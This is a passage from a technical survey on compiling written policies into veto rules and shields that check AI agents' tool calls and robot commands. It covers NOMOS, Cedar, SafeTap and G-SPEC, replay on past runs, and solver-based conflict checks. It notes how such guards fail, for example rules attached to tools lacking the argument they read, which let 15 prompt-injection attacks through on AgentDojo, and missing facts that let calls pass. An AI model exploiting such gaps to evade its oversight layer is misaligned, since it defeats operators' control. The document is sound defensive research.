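A clause in prose rarely names the function it restricts or the data needed to check it. One clause in the in-car system's policy requires closing any window more than 20% open when the air conditioning is turned on. To turn this into an executable rule, the compiler has to identify the tool that triggers the rule, a second tool that reads the window positions, the fields to compare, the threshold of 20, and the call that closes a window. If the windows are 25%, 100%, 0% and 10% open, the rule requires closing the first two, which are the driver's and the front passenger's. A veto rule needs the same information except the corrective call.

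In NOMOS, a rule has five parts:

$$r = (\text{id},\ \text{type},\ \text{tools},\ \text{predicate},\ \text{clause})$$

The clause is the policy sentence, copied word for word. The tools are the functions the rule guards. The predicate is a named condition that ordinary code checks against the current facts. The type is either a prohibition, which blocks a call while the predicate is true, or a precondition, which blocks a call until the predicate is true. For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition that guards the tool `update_reservation_flights` with the predicate `cabin_is_basic_economy`.

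The model must choose predicates from a fixed list, which has 34 entries across the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench. People write the code for each predicate in advance, along with two tables. Enable lists the tools that can lift a predicate's block, and Reads lists the arguments the predicate uses. The model can only write rules as "block when" followed by a condition from the list, and code then works out whether each rule is a prohibition or a precondition. Yu and colleagues adopted this format after an earlier version, in which the model wrote rules freely, produced some that blocked exactly the permitted case. Because the model's output varies, NOMOS runs the extraction five times and keeps the rules that appear in a majority of runs.

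Binding also determines which facts a rule can use. In ToolGuard, an earlier system, a model writes Python checks for each tool. Kang and colleagues point out that these checks don't receive the conversation, so they can't verify that the agent asked for confirmation. NOMOS takes facts from tool results and the user's messages, but never from the agent's claims.

### When a fact is missing

In the shop's Datalog rules, a missing order record blocked a refund under an `Allow` rule but could let it through under a `Deny` rule. Preconditions and prohibitions differ in the same way. If the approval database is down, neither `refund_approved` nor `refund_rejected` is true, so a precondition on the first blocks the refund and a prohibition on the second allows it. The two rules give the same verdict when the record exists, so an engineer who tests only with complete records won't notice the difference.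 NOMOS therefore prefers preconditions for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

Whether a missing fact blocks a call depends on the wording of the rule's predicate as well as the rule's type. The authentication rule that NOMOS compiled for retail is formally a prohibition, but its predicate, `user_not_authenticated`, is true until a lookup succeeds, so a missing fact blocks the call. Reviewers should work out what a rule does when each record it reads is missing.

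It is easy to write a rule that fails when data is missing, as two of the Cedar rules that Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) produced for a medical-records agent in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* show. Both require the user's confirmation before the agent writes to a patient's record, and both check the same flag in the session record. Rule 5.1 forbids the write unless the flag is true, while rule 2.4 forbids it if the flag is false. Each rule denied 416 calls on recorded runs, but if the session record is missing, rule 5.1 blocks the write and rule 2.4 doesn't. With both rules in place, the write is still blocked. Rule 2.4 alone would let it through, because this rule set permits anything that no rule forbids.

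A missing argument has the same effect as a missing record. Yu and colleagues also compiled rules for AgentDojo, the prompt-injection benchmark. One rule was meant to block messages to unknown recipients by checking the `recipient` argument. The compiler attached it to several Slack tools that have no such argument, so for those tools the predicate was always false and the rule never blocked anything. Of 105 attempted attacks, 15 succeeded, all through tools where the rule could not work.

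They then added a check that compares the arguments a predicate reads with the arguments the tool accepts. Where the two don't match, the compiler switches to a broader predicate that covers any target the user didn't name. With this change no attack succeeded, but the share of ordinary Slack tasks the agent completed fell from 57.1% to 14.3% (it was 90.5% with no rules). Many of those tasks involve posting to a channel or opening a link that the agent finds while reading, and the broader rule blocks these actions whether the channel or link came from a colleague or an attacker. A prohibition that never takes effect can therefore make a rule set seem to interfere less with ordinary tasks than it would if the prohibition worked.

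Some designers deliberately let calls through when a fact is missing. JevAct's compiled code reports a violation only if the records make it certain. To avoid false alarms, it reports no violation if a record is missing or the code crashes. A second model checks the questions that depend on the conversation. But a payment system that reused this code would need to block the call when a record was missing.

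### Checking the candidate rules

Yu and colleagues found that many of the rules a model extracts can't work at all. In their clearest example, the retail policy tells the agent to start the conversation by authenticating the customer, which it does by looking up their user ID from an email address or from a name and postcode. The model turned this into a rule that blocks every tool, including the lookups needed for authentication, until the customer has been authenticated.

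If the layer requires authentication before "every tool" call, it also blocks the two lookups, `find_user_id_by_name_zip` and `find_user_id_by_email`. Nothing else in the retail domain can authenticate a customer, so the agent can't use any tool for the rest of the conversation.

The Enable table makes this easy to detect, because it lists those two tools as the ones that lift the block. If $T$ is the set of tools that a rule with predicate $p$ guards, the repair is

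$$T \leftarrow T \setminus \mathrm{Enable}(p)$$

The repaired rule still guards ten other tools, including those for reading orders and changing addresses. The same defect appeared in four of the 53 retail candidates.

The remaining checks also need only the rule, the tool definitions and the two tables:

- **Confirmation on reads:** a confirmation rule may guard only state-changing tools. Some airline candidates also covered eight read-only tools, so the agent would have needed the customer's approval to look up a flight's status.
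- **Arguments:** the tool must accept an argument that the predicate reads. Five airline candidates attached the clause about travel insurance to the tool for changing flights, which lacks the argument the predicate reads.
- **Satisfiability:** some tool must be able to lift the block. An authentication rule fails this check in the airline domain, where no tool authenticates anyone, so it would block its tools forever.
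- **Scope:** a rule that covers all tools must either apply generally, as authentication does, or narrow to specific tools.
- **Contradiction:** two rules may not demand incompatible states of the same tool.
- **Existence:** the tools the rule names must exist. No candidate failed this check.

| Fate of the candidates | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from five extraction runs | 79 | 53 |
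| Blocked the tools that satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Required confirmation for reads | 5 | 0 |
| Read an argument the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| Could never be satisfied | 5 | 0 |
| Covered all tools without good reason | 11 | 2 |
| **Candidates with structural defects** | **29 (36.7%)** | **7 (13.2%)** |
| Rejected as minority candidates | 3 | 1 |
| Merged as duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| **Rules enforced** | **10** | **5** |

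Most of the drop from 79 candidates to 10 rules comes from merging duplicates, since the model read the same policy five times. The compiler repaired some of the defective candidates rather than discarding them.

A better measure of the checks is what NOMOS would have deployed without them. Yu and colleagues compiled a separate batch of candidates with all the checks off. Eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could never function. With all the checks on, every rule could function.

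Rules extracted by a stronger model still need the checks. Yu and colleagues did most of their extraction with gemma-4-26B, a small open-weight model, but they also compiled the airline policy with an unnamed frontier model. Six of the frontier model's 91 candidate rules read arguments their tools don't have. It also produced an authentication rule guarding all 14 airline tools, which would have refused every call. NOMOS caught the authentication rule because it repeats most of the checks each time it loads a rule file. Repeating them also protects against mistakes in hand-edited rules.

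All of these checks except the one for contradictions test one rule at a time, so two rules that each block the tool the other needs can still pass.

### Replaying the rules on past runs

A rule can pass every structural check and still mean the wrong thing. The telecom policy in τ²-bench requires the agent to always check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. NOMOS turned this into a rule that prohibits sending a payment request while a bill is overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The predicate and the tool both exist and fit together, so the rule passes every structural check.

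To catch such rules, Yu and colleagues replay the compiled rules over recorded runs of an agent that had no veto layer. They look only at runs in which the agent passed the task, and for each pair of rule and tool they compute

$$\text{refusal rate} = \frac{\text{calls the rule would have refused}}{\text{all calls to that tool}}$$

A rule-tool pair that refuses at least 90% of such calls needs repair. The telecom rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests (95.9%). About half of the successful telecom runs included a payment request, so deploying the rule would have broken many tasks that the agent could already do. The same rule also guarded the tool for resuming a suspended phone line, and it refused none of the 44 calls to that tool. The right repair is therefore to remove the rule from the payment request tool and keep it on the line resumption tool.

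The replay needs no model calls or new test cases, but its results are harder to interpret than they look. An agent can pass a task while breaking the policy, so some of the refusals are correct. A live agent would also try something else after a refusal, whereas the recording continues as if the action had been allowed.

No airline or retail rule reached the 90% threshold. The closest was the rule requiring confirmation before a booking, which refused five of six calls in successful airline runs. Most refusals by the confirmation rules were arguably right, because NOMOS requires a new "yes" for every change and the agent had made a second change after only one "yes".

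At least one bad rule also went unnoticed at first. The airline policy lets customers upgrade the cabin even on basic economy tickets, but the rule against modifying basic economy flights refuses those upgrades too. Yu and colleagues found this later by having a frontier model review the refusals and then checking the disputed ones against the transcripts. A rule that wrongly refuses one unusual kind of request will rarely have a refusal rate near 90%, so someone should read a sample of the refused calls whatever the rate is.

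JevAct's compiler makes heavier use of logged calls, running its generated code on past calls and showing the model up to 16 that the code flagged, along with the records the code had read. The model then fixes whatever it judges to be a bug, such as code that treated the message "User not found" as a customer record. Nobody has to label the calls as right or wrong. On airline tasks kept out of this process, one round of repair cut false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct state-changing calls.

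The compiler in *Think Before You Act* also discards any question for the second model that signals a violation on more than 10% of a tool's past calls, on the assumption that real violations are rare. This removed 17 of 86 airline questions. The assumption does not hold for every agent. In Yu and colleagues' airline runs, about two thirds of state-changing calls broke the policy, and a 10% cut-off would have discarded their confirmation rule, which contributed more than any other rule. It is therefore worth estimating how often the agent breaks the policy before choosing a threshold.

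### What changed when the rules went live

Yu and colleagues then ran agents on the airline and retail tasks with and without the compiled rules, using gemma-4-26B as both agent and simulated customer. They counted violations with separate sets of handwritten rules, 16 for airline and 11 for retail. If they had counted with the compiled rules, the score would have been close to perfect by construction.

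| | Airline, no rules | Airline, with rules | Retail, no rules | Retail, with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls executed | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

Airline calls fell by two thirds, so part of the improvement comes from the agent doing less. But it still completed more tasks, which suggests that most of what the layer blocked was not useful work. In retail, calls barely changed, and violations still fell from 188 to 40.

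The violation rates depend on how one reads the confirmation clause. The hand-written rules require a separate "yes" for each change. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent announced together, the rates without the compiled rules drop to 36.8% in airline and 13.6% in retail. Adding the compiled rules still reduces them to 2.6% and 5.3%.

The evidence on task success is weaker. The airline gain of 8.4 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 18.0. Consistency improved more clearly, as the share of airline tasks that the agent could expect to complete three times out of three rose from 23.0% to 37.0%, with an interval for the difference that excludes zero. The small retail loss could easily be due to chance. Blocking a forbidden airline cancellation or change gives the agent another try at a task it would otherwise fail, because the violation leaves the database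 in the wrong state. Blocking violations did less for the retail score because 52 retail runs without the rules passed the benchmark despite a violation.

Of the 40 remaining retail violations, 21 fall under two clauses for which NOMOS produced no rule. One of these clauses governs which payment methods can receive a refund.

Both the agent here and the second one tested, Llama-3.3-70B, are much weaker than current frontier models. Without the rules, Llama broke the policy in 86.9% of its state-changing airline calls, and adding them raised its task success from 22.8% to 46.8%. FORGE's results with stronger models suggest that an agent that already follows the policy most of the time would gain less.

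### A generator and two critics

Mondl and colleagues use a loop instead of a fixed vocabulary to translate policies into Cedar. Their program first uses the tool definitions to build a schema, which lists the actions and data that may be used in rules. Gemini 3 Pro then writes candidate rules from the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and the policy documents.

Two critics review the candidate rules. The "hard" critic uses Cedar's own tools to check for syntax errors, references to things outside the schema, rules that can never apply, and rules that conflict. The "soft" critic uses two calls to a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare the rules with the original text. Any problems they find go back to the generator, which tries again.

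Mondl and colleagues tested their Cedar rules on MedAgentBench, a benchmark for agents that work with electronic medical records. The benchmark has no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues had earlier written one with 88 rules and coded checks for 23 of them by hand. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs through their Cedar rules. Of 300 ordinary runs that had passed the hand-coded checks, 167 (55.7%) had at least one call blocked by the Cedar rules. They took this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the hand-coded checks do.

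That conclusion is probably true, but the block rate is weak evidence for it. The Cedar rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs that included an attempt to write to a record. A single rule refusing all writes would have blocked all 86. A higher block rate could mean that the rules enforce more of the policy or that they refuse more legitimate work. Mondl and colleagues didn't measure how many of the blocks were wrong or whether agents could still finish their tasks. The two confirmation rules denied more calls than any others, so much of the total may just reflect missing confirmations in the recordings. Claude Opus 4.7 also transcribed some of the rules from the code of an existing tool server rather than from the policy.

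A direct measure of coverage would list the policy's clauses and mark which ones have a rule. The comments in the published rule files do part of this. They show that four of the policy's eight sections have no rules, because those sections concern what the agent says and how it reasons, which no condition on a tool call can express. The comments also record the correction of an earlier rule that blocked every urgent order, although the policy allows urgency when the user has asked for it. That rule was valid Cedar, so finding the error required comparing it with the policy.

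### How much formal machinery this needs

Yu and colleagues argue that translating a policy into rules needs no theorem prover or solver, because simple comparisons of names caught every structural defect they saw. Others use more elaborate methods. According to their developers, VeriGuard has a model write policy code and then proves that the code meets a formal contract, while ToolGuard regenerates each check until it passes tests that a model wrote. Another group translates policies into solver constraints with human guidance.

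NOMOS can rely on simple checks largely because its rules are simple. A rule only connects a predicate from the list to some tools, so there isn't much to prove about it. The difficult logic is in the code behind the 34 predicates, which people wrote and the checks don't verify. If a model writes that code too, as in VeriGuard and JevAct, much more can go wrong, and a proof or a good set of tests is more useful.

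Proving what a rule does won't show whether its writer misunderstood the policy. A verifier could confirm that the telecom rule blocks payment requests while a bill is overdue, even if the policy meant something else. Someone has to compare the rule with the sentence it came from. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that each requirement has at least one rule and that each rule has a requirement that justifies it. In *AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026), a reviewer approves each small condition beside its source sentence before a verifier checks the finished policy against the approved conditions.

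The airline rules that people wrote by hand contained the same mistake about cabin upgrades as the compiled ones, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. When Yu and colleagues enforced the hand-written rules, the agent completed 42.8% of airline tasks, compared with 47.6% for the compiled rules and 46.4% for rules compiled by the frontier model. The 4.8-point lead of the compiled rules over the hand-written ones has a 95% confidence interval from 0.4 to 9.6 percentage points, so it may be very small. The lead is also within noise when a task counts only if all five attempts succeed. The difference between the two compiled sets could easily be chance.

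The evidence for simple checks comes mainly from two customer-service policies and a compiler that Yu and colleagues haven't released, although they published the rules. For a policy of similar size, it seems reasonable to start with the structural checks and the replay, then have someone who knows the policy read every rule next to its clause. With ten or fifteen rules, that reading takes an afternoon at most. Solvers become more useful as the number of rules grows, because a reader can check each rule against its clause but can't track every way the rules might interact.

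## Guarding physical actions that cannot be stopped at the last moment

A veto layer can stop a refund by refusing it, but a moving robot keeps moving after the layer refuses a command. A rule that checks only the next action can therefore approve a command that does no immediate harm but leaves the robot unable to avoid breaking a rule later.

### Why a rule at the wall acts too late

Suppose a language model steers a warehouse robot, and the policy forbids hitting the wall. The robot moves at $v = 4$ m/s, and its brakes slow it by $b = 2$ m/s². Its stopping distance is

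$$\frac{v^2}{2b} = \frac{16}{4} = 4\ \text{m}.$$

If a rule starts the braking 1 m from the wall, the robot hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s.

Braking at 4 m is also too late, because the layer doesn't check continuously. Suppose it makes a decision every 0.5 s. If it approves another period at full speed, the robot covers 2 m before the next decision and must still have 4 m left to stop. The layer can therefore approve full speed only at 6 m or more. At 5.9 m, the robot wouldn't hit the wall in the next half second, but it would end up 3.9 m away, too close to stop.

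The threshold also depends on the command. If the model proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² for one period, the robot travels 2.25 m, reaches 5 m/s and then needs 6.25 m to stop, which makes 8.5 m in total. In general, the layer can approve an acceleration $a$ for a period $\Delta$ at distance $d$ only if

$$d \ \ge\ v\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}a\Delta^2 + \frac{(v+a\Delta)^2}{2b}.$$

The same problem arises without motion whenever a machine must continue an action for some time after starting it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. The inflow can reach 2 litres per second, the outflow may be zero, and the inflow valve must stay open for at least three seconds once it opens, to limit wear. Opening the valve at 94 litres could bring the tank to 100, so the controller may not open it above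 93.

### Recoverable states and shields

Let $F$ be the set of states that break no rule. The recoverable set $W$ is the largest part of $F$ with the following property: in every state of $W$, the agent has at least one action that keeps it in $W$ whatever the environment does. A shield is a program that permits only such actions. If $\delta(s,a,e)$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the environment responds with $e$, then

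$$\text{the shield permits } a \text{ in } s \iff \delta(s,a,e) \in W \text{ for every possible } e.$$

Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game in which the environment tries to force a violation. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, it could lead to a violation that nothing later could prevent.

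Schneider's monitor for safety properties didn't need a recoverable set, because it could always end the run before the bad step. A monitor for a robot moving at 4 m/s does need one, because ending the program doesn't stop the robot.

### Computing the set by hand

A robot moving toward a wall on a small grid can illustrate the computation. Each state consists of the robot's speed, in cells per step, and the number of free cells between it and the wall. At each step, the robot can reduce its speed by one, keep it the same, or increase it by one, up to a maximum of 3. It then moves the number of cells given by its new speed, and crashes if fewer cells are free.

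The procedure starts with all the states and removes the losing ones in rounds. Round 1 removes every state in which every action causes an immediate crash. At speed 3 the shortest move is two cells, so round 1 removes the states with zero or one free cell. At speed 2 the shortest move is one cell, so round 1 removes only the state with zero free cells.

Round 2 removes every state in which each action either crashes the robot or leads to a state already removed. This applies at speed 3 with two free cells, where braking uses up both cells and leaves the robot at speed 2 with none. Round 3 removes nothing, so the procedure stops.

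| Free cells | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | recoverable | recoverable | removed in round 1 | removed in round 1 |
| 1 | recoverable | recoverable | recoverable | removed in round 1 |
| 2 | recoverable | recoverable | recoverable | removed in round 2 |
| 3 or more | recoverable | recoverable | recoverable | recoverable |

Now suppose the robot is at speed 2 with five free cells, and the model proposes speeding up. The robot could move three cells and brake on the following step without crashing, but it would crash on the step after that. A check of only the next action would approve the command. The shield blocks it because it leads to speed 3 with two free cells.

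So far, the environment has not affected the robot's moves. If the floor may be slippery, so that any move can carry the robot one cell too far, a state is losing if every action could fail because of a slip. At speed 2 the robot then needs two free cells instead of one, and at speed 3 it needs five instead of three.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), a review by researchers who developed the method, reports that the time this takes grows only linearly with the size of the game. The difficulty is that each new variable multiplies the number of states. The researchers recommend leaving out variables that don't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination, and report that current methods handle billions of states.

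### SafeTap: a shield for a four-legged robot

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) puts a shield between a language model and a simulated four-legged robot. Its way of describing movement comes from *SayTap* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 turned a command in everyday language into a pattern of ones and zeros that specified which feet should touch the ground and when. A separately trained controller moved the joints, and *SayTap* worked on a real robot.

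SafeTap encodes each command as a bitvector, a string of bits with a fixed length. Of its 17 bits, eight give the current and next foot contacts, two the gait, four the speed (from 0 to 15), and one each the turn direction, crouching and jumping. Another 20 bits hold the readings: terrain, slope, distance to an obstacle, wind, battery level and whether something has disturbed the robot. The rules combine these fields over time:

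- On slippery terrain, the speed must be at most 3.
- On a slope above 8, the robot must not gallop.
- With the battery below 2, it must not jump.
- After a disturbance, it must eventually walk.

A monitor that can only stop things could not enforce the last rule, but a shield can issue the walking command itself.

Before the robot runs, Rodríguez and Sánchez build the shield by reactive synthesis, which computes a program that satisfies the rules for every sequence of readings the environment model allows. At each step, the shield looks up the current readings and the proposed command in a table. It passes a safe command unchanged and replaces an unsafe one with a permitted command from a precomputed function. In their example, "Gallop forward quickly" on slippery ground becomes a trot at moderate speed, and a second language model explains the change.

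The evaluation covered 480 scenarios of 20 simulated seconds each, across four robot types, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the language model. Without the shield, there were 495 violations when a person gave the commands and 560 when a model planned them. With the shield, there were none. Like Agent-C's perfect conformance to its own rules, this result mainly shows that the implementation works.

In a further test with odd commands such as "Show us how nervous you are", Rodríguez and Sánchez counted 104 instability events without the shield but gave no count with it, so the test does not show whether the shield makes the robot fall less often. The shield intervened about 7% of the time, and average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. If that speed is on the 0-to-15 scale, replacing 7% of the commands could lower the average by only about 1, so most of the slowdown remains unexplained.

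The encoding also leaves out the robot's actual speed, which matters for the braking problem. The only speed it includes is the commanded one, so when the ground turns slippery, a command of 3 satisfies the rule immediately, even if the robot is still moving much faster. To cover this, the model would have to include how quickly the robot slows down.

The shield took 0.08 to 0.11 of the 20 milliseconds available per decision at 50 decisions per second, which is plausible for a table lookup. The reported 3.2 to 3.9 milliseconds for the language model is much harder to believe. A hosted model of that size normally takes far longer to respond, and Rodríguez and Sánchez don't explain the figure. They have not yet tested the shield on a physical robot.

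### G-SPEC: when the machine is a mobile network

Actions on infrastructure can also be hard to stop at the last moment. Once a network has routed traffic to equipment that no longer exists, the data is lost. In *Graph-Symbolic Policy Enforcement and Control (G-SPEC)*, Vijay and Ethiraj (2025) describe a layer that checks a model's repair plans for a 5G network before they run.

G-SPEC keeps a graph of the network's components and connections. A small telecom model, TSLAM-4B, proposes a plan as a series of actions, and G-SPEC applies them one by one to a copy of the graph. After each action, it checks that the components named in the action exist and tests 88 rules written in SHACL, a standard language for constraints on graph data. If any step fails, G-SPEC refuses the whole plan. In one scenario, a connection became too slow and GPT-4 proposed restarting a central component, which would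 have caused a network-wide outage. G-SPEC approved rerouting the traffic through another component after checking that it was active and had enough capacity.

Vijay and Ethiraj tested 500 synthetic faults on a simulated network of 450 nodes:

| | GPT-4 | GPT-4, fine-tuned | G-SPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 82.4% | 86.8% | 94.1% |
| Safety violations | 8.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Hallucinations | 14.6% | 8.2% | 0.2% |

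Without the graph checks, violations rose to 7.8% and repairs fell to 76.2%. Without the SHACL rules, violations were 2.3% and repairs were 89.3%. With both kinds of check in place but TSLAM-4B removed, violations were 2.1%. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because a layer that checks every plan should prevent the violations its rules define, whichever model wrote the plan. All the figures for that variant except the checking time match those for fine-tuned GPT-4 with no checks.

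The checks took 142 milliseconds on average, and only 314 on a synthetic network of 100,000 nodes, because G-SPEC examines just the part of the graph near the fault. Vijay and Ethiraj consider this fast enough for management tasks that take seconds, but not for radio control loops that must respond within 10 milliseconds.

Testing a whole plan covers more future steps than testing one action, but it doesn't show that the system can recover from the final state. For example, one rule rejects any plan that cuts capacity by more than 20% in a single round. Three rounds of 20% cuts would each pass, but together they would leave only 51% of the original capacity. A limit on the total capacity lost since a fixed starting point would prevent this.

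### What the guarantee assumes

A shield's guarantee holds only if the sensor readings are accurate. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a drone out of every state marked "collision" but can't ensure that the vision system recognises an obstacle.

The environment model must also cover everything that can happen. One of SafeTap's example assumptions is that the slope changes by at most 2 units between steps, but a kerb could change it by more. In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, any behaviour outside the model counts as a win for the agent, so the shield's guarantee no longer holds from that point on. The layer should therefore detect such behaviour and switch to a fallback, such as braking or landing.

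Making the model more pessimistic causes the shield to block useful actions more often. Könighofer and colleagues describe probabilistic shields as a compromise. These permit an action if the risk of an accident within a set number of steps can still be kept below a threshold. However, the shield assesses the risk at each step without counting risks already taken, so an agent that takes a small permitted risk every time can end up well above the threshold for the whole journey.

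Old readings are another problem. If the warehouse robot's distance reading is half a second old, the robot may already be 2 m closer to the wall, so the threshold for full speed rises from 6 m to 8 m. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) built shields that allow for everything that could have happened since the last reading. They tested the shields in a driving simulator, with the same braking rate and control period as the warehouse example. Longer delays made the car brake earlier, and no collisions occurred in the scenarios tested. Computing the shield for two cars at a junction took 13 seconds with a delay of one step and 167 seconds with a delay of three steps.

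The loss of useful work was clearer in a simpler game, in which a robot collects treasures while avoiding a child. With a delay of three steps instead of none, one version of the shield intervened 122 times per game instead of 91, and the robot's score fell from 42.5 to 26.8. In a test with pedestrians, rounding the continuous world into a grid sometimes led the shield to states with no permitted action, though the car never broke the safety rule.

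G-SPEC deals with delay more simply, by refusing to act on data more than 15 seconds old. It still treats a reading from 14 seconds ago as current. Vijay and Ethiraj acknowledge this "blind interval" and rely on lower-level safeguards in the network to cover it.

The language model's delay also matters. If the model takes three seconds to respond, the warehouse robot travels 12 m at full speed over six control periods without a new command. The shield has to treat a missing command as a proposal to continue, and brake when continuing is no longer safe.

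### Replacing an action or refusing it

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) compared the two responses in simulated driving, using learned guards instead of symbolic rules. One guard stopped the simulation whenever it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. This gave it the lowest crash rate, but the car reached its goal no more often than without a guard, and a real car can't stop instantly.

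Pandya and colleagues paired the same guard with a recovery policy that reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way. Success did not improve substantially, because the guard usually raised the alarm too late for the policy to avoid the crash. Their own guard, ReGuard, learned to predict whether a crash would eventually follow and to steer away in time, and it had the highest success rate of the guards they compared. However, it overestimated when it could recover, recognising only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery would fail. Where engineers can write down a reliable model of the machine, computing the recoverable set avoids this kind of error.

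Replacing an action is better than refusing it when doing nothing is dangerous and the layer has a substitute known to be safe, such as braking in front of a wall. Refusal is better for a refund, because it leaves the money in place, whereas paying a different amount would be a decision nobody asked the layer to make. Many machines need both responses. The layer can refuse to start a parked robot, but once the robot is moving, the layer must have a safe command ready for every control period.

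The choice of substitute affects how much useful work the robot still does. The basic shield of Alshiekh and colleagues picks any safe action, but in another version the agent ranks several actions and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one. A language model could supply the ranking by proposing "trot, otherwise walk, otherwise stop". The layer should also report which command it carried out, because a model that plans as if the robot had galloped will plan its next move from the wrong position.

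## Finding rules and goals that cannot all be satisfied

A veto layer can enforce every rule correctly and still leave an agent unable to do its job if rules or goals conflict. Two rules can give opposite verdicts on the same call. A set of rules can block every way of finishing a task, even if no two of them conflict on any call. Two agents can also have incompatible goals, even if the layer would allow every action either of them takes. A solver can check for all three problems before deployment, using a separate query for each. Conflicts that come only from timing, such as two agents spending the same balance at once, need other methods.

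### Opposite verdicts on one call

Suppose the shop permits refunds from $500 up to $1,000 once a manager has approved them, and forbids refunds above $400 through its chat channel:

$$P:\ \text{approved} \wedge 500 \le \text{amount} < 1000$$

$$F:\ \text{channel}=\text{chat} \wedge \text{amount} > 400$$

To find out whether any call falls under both rules, an engineer leaves the whole request open and asks an SMT solver to satisfy

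$$D \wedge P \wedge F.$$

$D$ contains the constraints that every real request satisfies, for example that amounts are positive and that an order has only one status. Without $D$, the solver may report conflicts over impossible calls, such as a change to an order that is both pending and delivered. In this example, the solver finds a conflict that can actually occur, over an approved refund of $640 in chat.

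Many overlaps are deliberate. A rule that permits refunds below $1,000 overlaps with one that forbids refunds larger than the payment, because the prohibition is there to limit the permission. It is often more useful to ask whether the permission ever has any effect, which means looking for a solution to

$$D \wedge P \wedge \neg F.$$

An approved refund by phone is a solution, so the permission still has an effect. If the shop then closes its phone line and chat is the only channel left, $D$ changes and the query has no solution. The permission no longer has any effect, which is probably a mistake, since somebody wrote it for a reason.

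Some existing tools run checks like these. According to Yu and colleagues, Progent has an SMT-based check for overlapping conditions but doesn't check whether a rule can work at all. Palumbo and colleagues note that someone writing a Datalog policy can query the conditions under which its rules would block a sensitive action. Similar queries can check coverage by looking for harmful calls that no rule stops.

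At runtime, the deny-overrides convention resolves the conflict, so the layer refuses the $640 refund in chat. But a manager has approved the refund, and the agent has no way to pay the waiting customer. The convention determines the outcome without showing whether the shop wanted it.

An older classification helps to explain why. Lupu and Sloman (1999), in *Conflicts in policy-based distributed systems management*, studied policies for automated agents that administer computer systems. In *Conflict analysis for management policies*, an earlier paper, they separate authorisation policies, which state what a manager may or may not do, from obligation policies, which state what a manager must or must not do. This gives several ways for policies to conflict:

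- **Permission against prohibition:** one policy permits an action and another forbids it.
- **Obligation against prohibition:** one policy requires an action and another forbids it.
- **Permissions that clash only together:** two policies let the same manager both sign cheques and approve payments.

Deny-overrides resolves a conflict between a permission and a prohibition, because nobody has to use a permission, but not one between an obligation and a prohibition, because the obligation still stands after the refusal. The cheque example is contradictory only once someone adds the principle that different people should do the two jobs.

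### Naming the rules that block a task

A customer returns a camera and should get $899 back. The shop has four rules: each refund must be under $500, an order can have at most one refund, refunds must not total more than the payment, and the money must go to the original card. No two of these rules contradict each other, and each allows many different refunds. But the agent can't return the $899, because a single refund must be under $500 and the layer blocks a second one.

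To catch this, the query has to include the task. With $a_1, \dots, a_n$ as the refunds on the order, the solver must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = 899 \ \wedge\ a_i < 500 \text{ for every } i \ \wedge\ n \le 1$$

along with the other two rules, and it finds that no solution exists.

When a solver finds no solution to a set of eighty rules, the user needs a minimal conflicting subset to see which rules clash. This is a set of constraints that has no solution but gains one if any single member is removed. Many solvers can return a conflicting subset, though not always a minimal one. A simple way to shrink it is to remove each constraint in turn and rerun the solver, putting the constraint back only if a solution appears.

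| Constraint taken out | Solution to the rest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Money goes to the original card | None | Stays out |
| Refunds total at most the payment | None | Stays out |
| At most one refund per order | Refunds of $450 and $449 | Goes back in |
| Each refund under $500 | One refund of $899 | Goes back in |
| The customer gets $899 back | No refund at all | Goes back in |

The $500 limit, the limit of one refund, and the task itself cannot all be satisfied together, although any two of them can, so checking rules in pairs would have missed the conflict. The conflicting subset doesn't show which constraint is wrong. A rule set can also contain several such subsets, so the engineer has to run the query again after a repair.

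Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, shows how to present such a subset to a person. In the main test case, a self-driving car is travelling at 120 km/h when heavy rain cuts its sensor range to 30 metres, and an AI system must choose the speed the car should reach in five seconds. To stop within 30 metres, the car can go at most 55 km/h. To avoid being hit from behind, it may slow by at most 2 m/s², which leaves it at 84 km/h or more. Zhang's framework, CAAF, names the two rules and lists options with their drawbacks, and a person chooses among them. The options include handing control to the driver, fitting better sensors, and allowing braking at 3.6 m/s², which makes 55 km/h possible but is less comfortable.

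In CAAF, ordinary code tests each speed the model proposes, but a language model concludes that no speed can work. A few failed tests don't prove that conclusion, but a solver can prove it from the two inequalities.

### Two rules that block each other's release

The shop's `verify_customer` tool checks identity documents, and its `open_case` tool starts a support case. One rule blocks `open_case` until the agent has verified the customer, so that strangers can't open cases in someone else's name. Another blocks `verify_customer` until a case is open, so that the agent looks at identity documents only for a recorded reason. `process_refund` requires both a verified customer and an open case.

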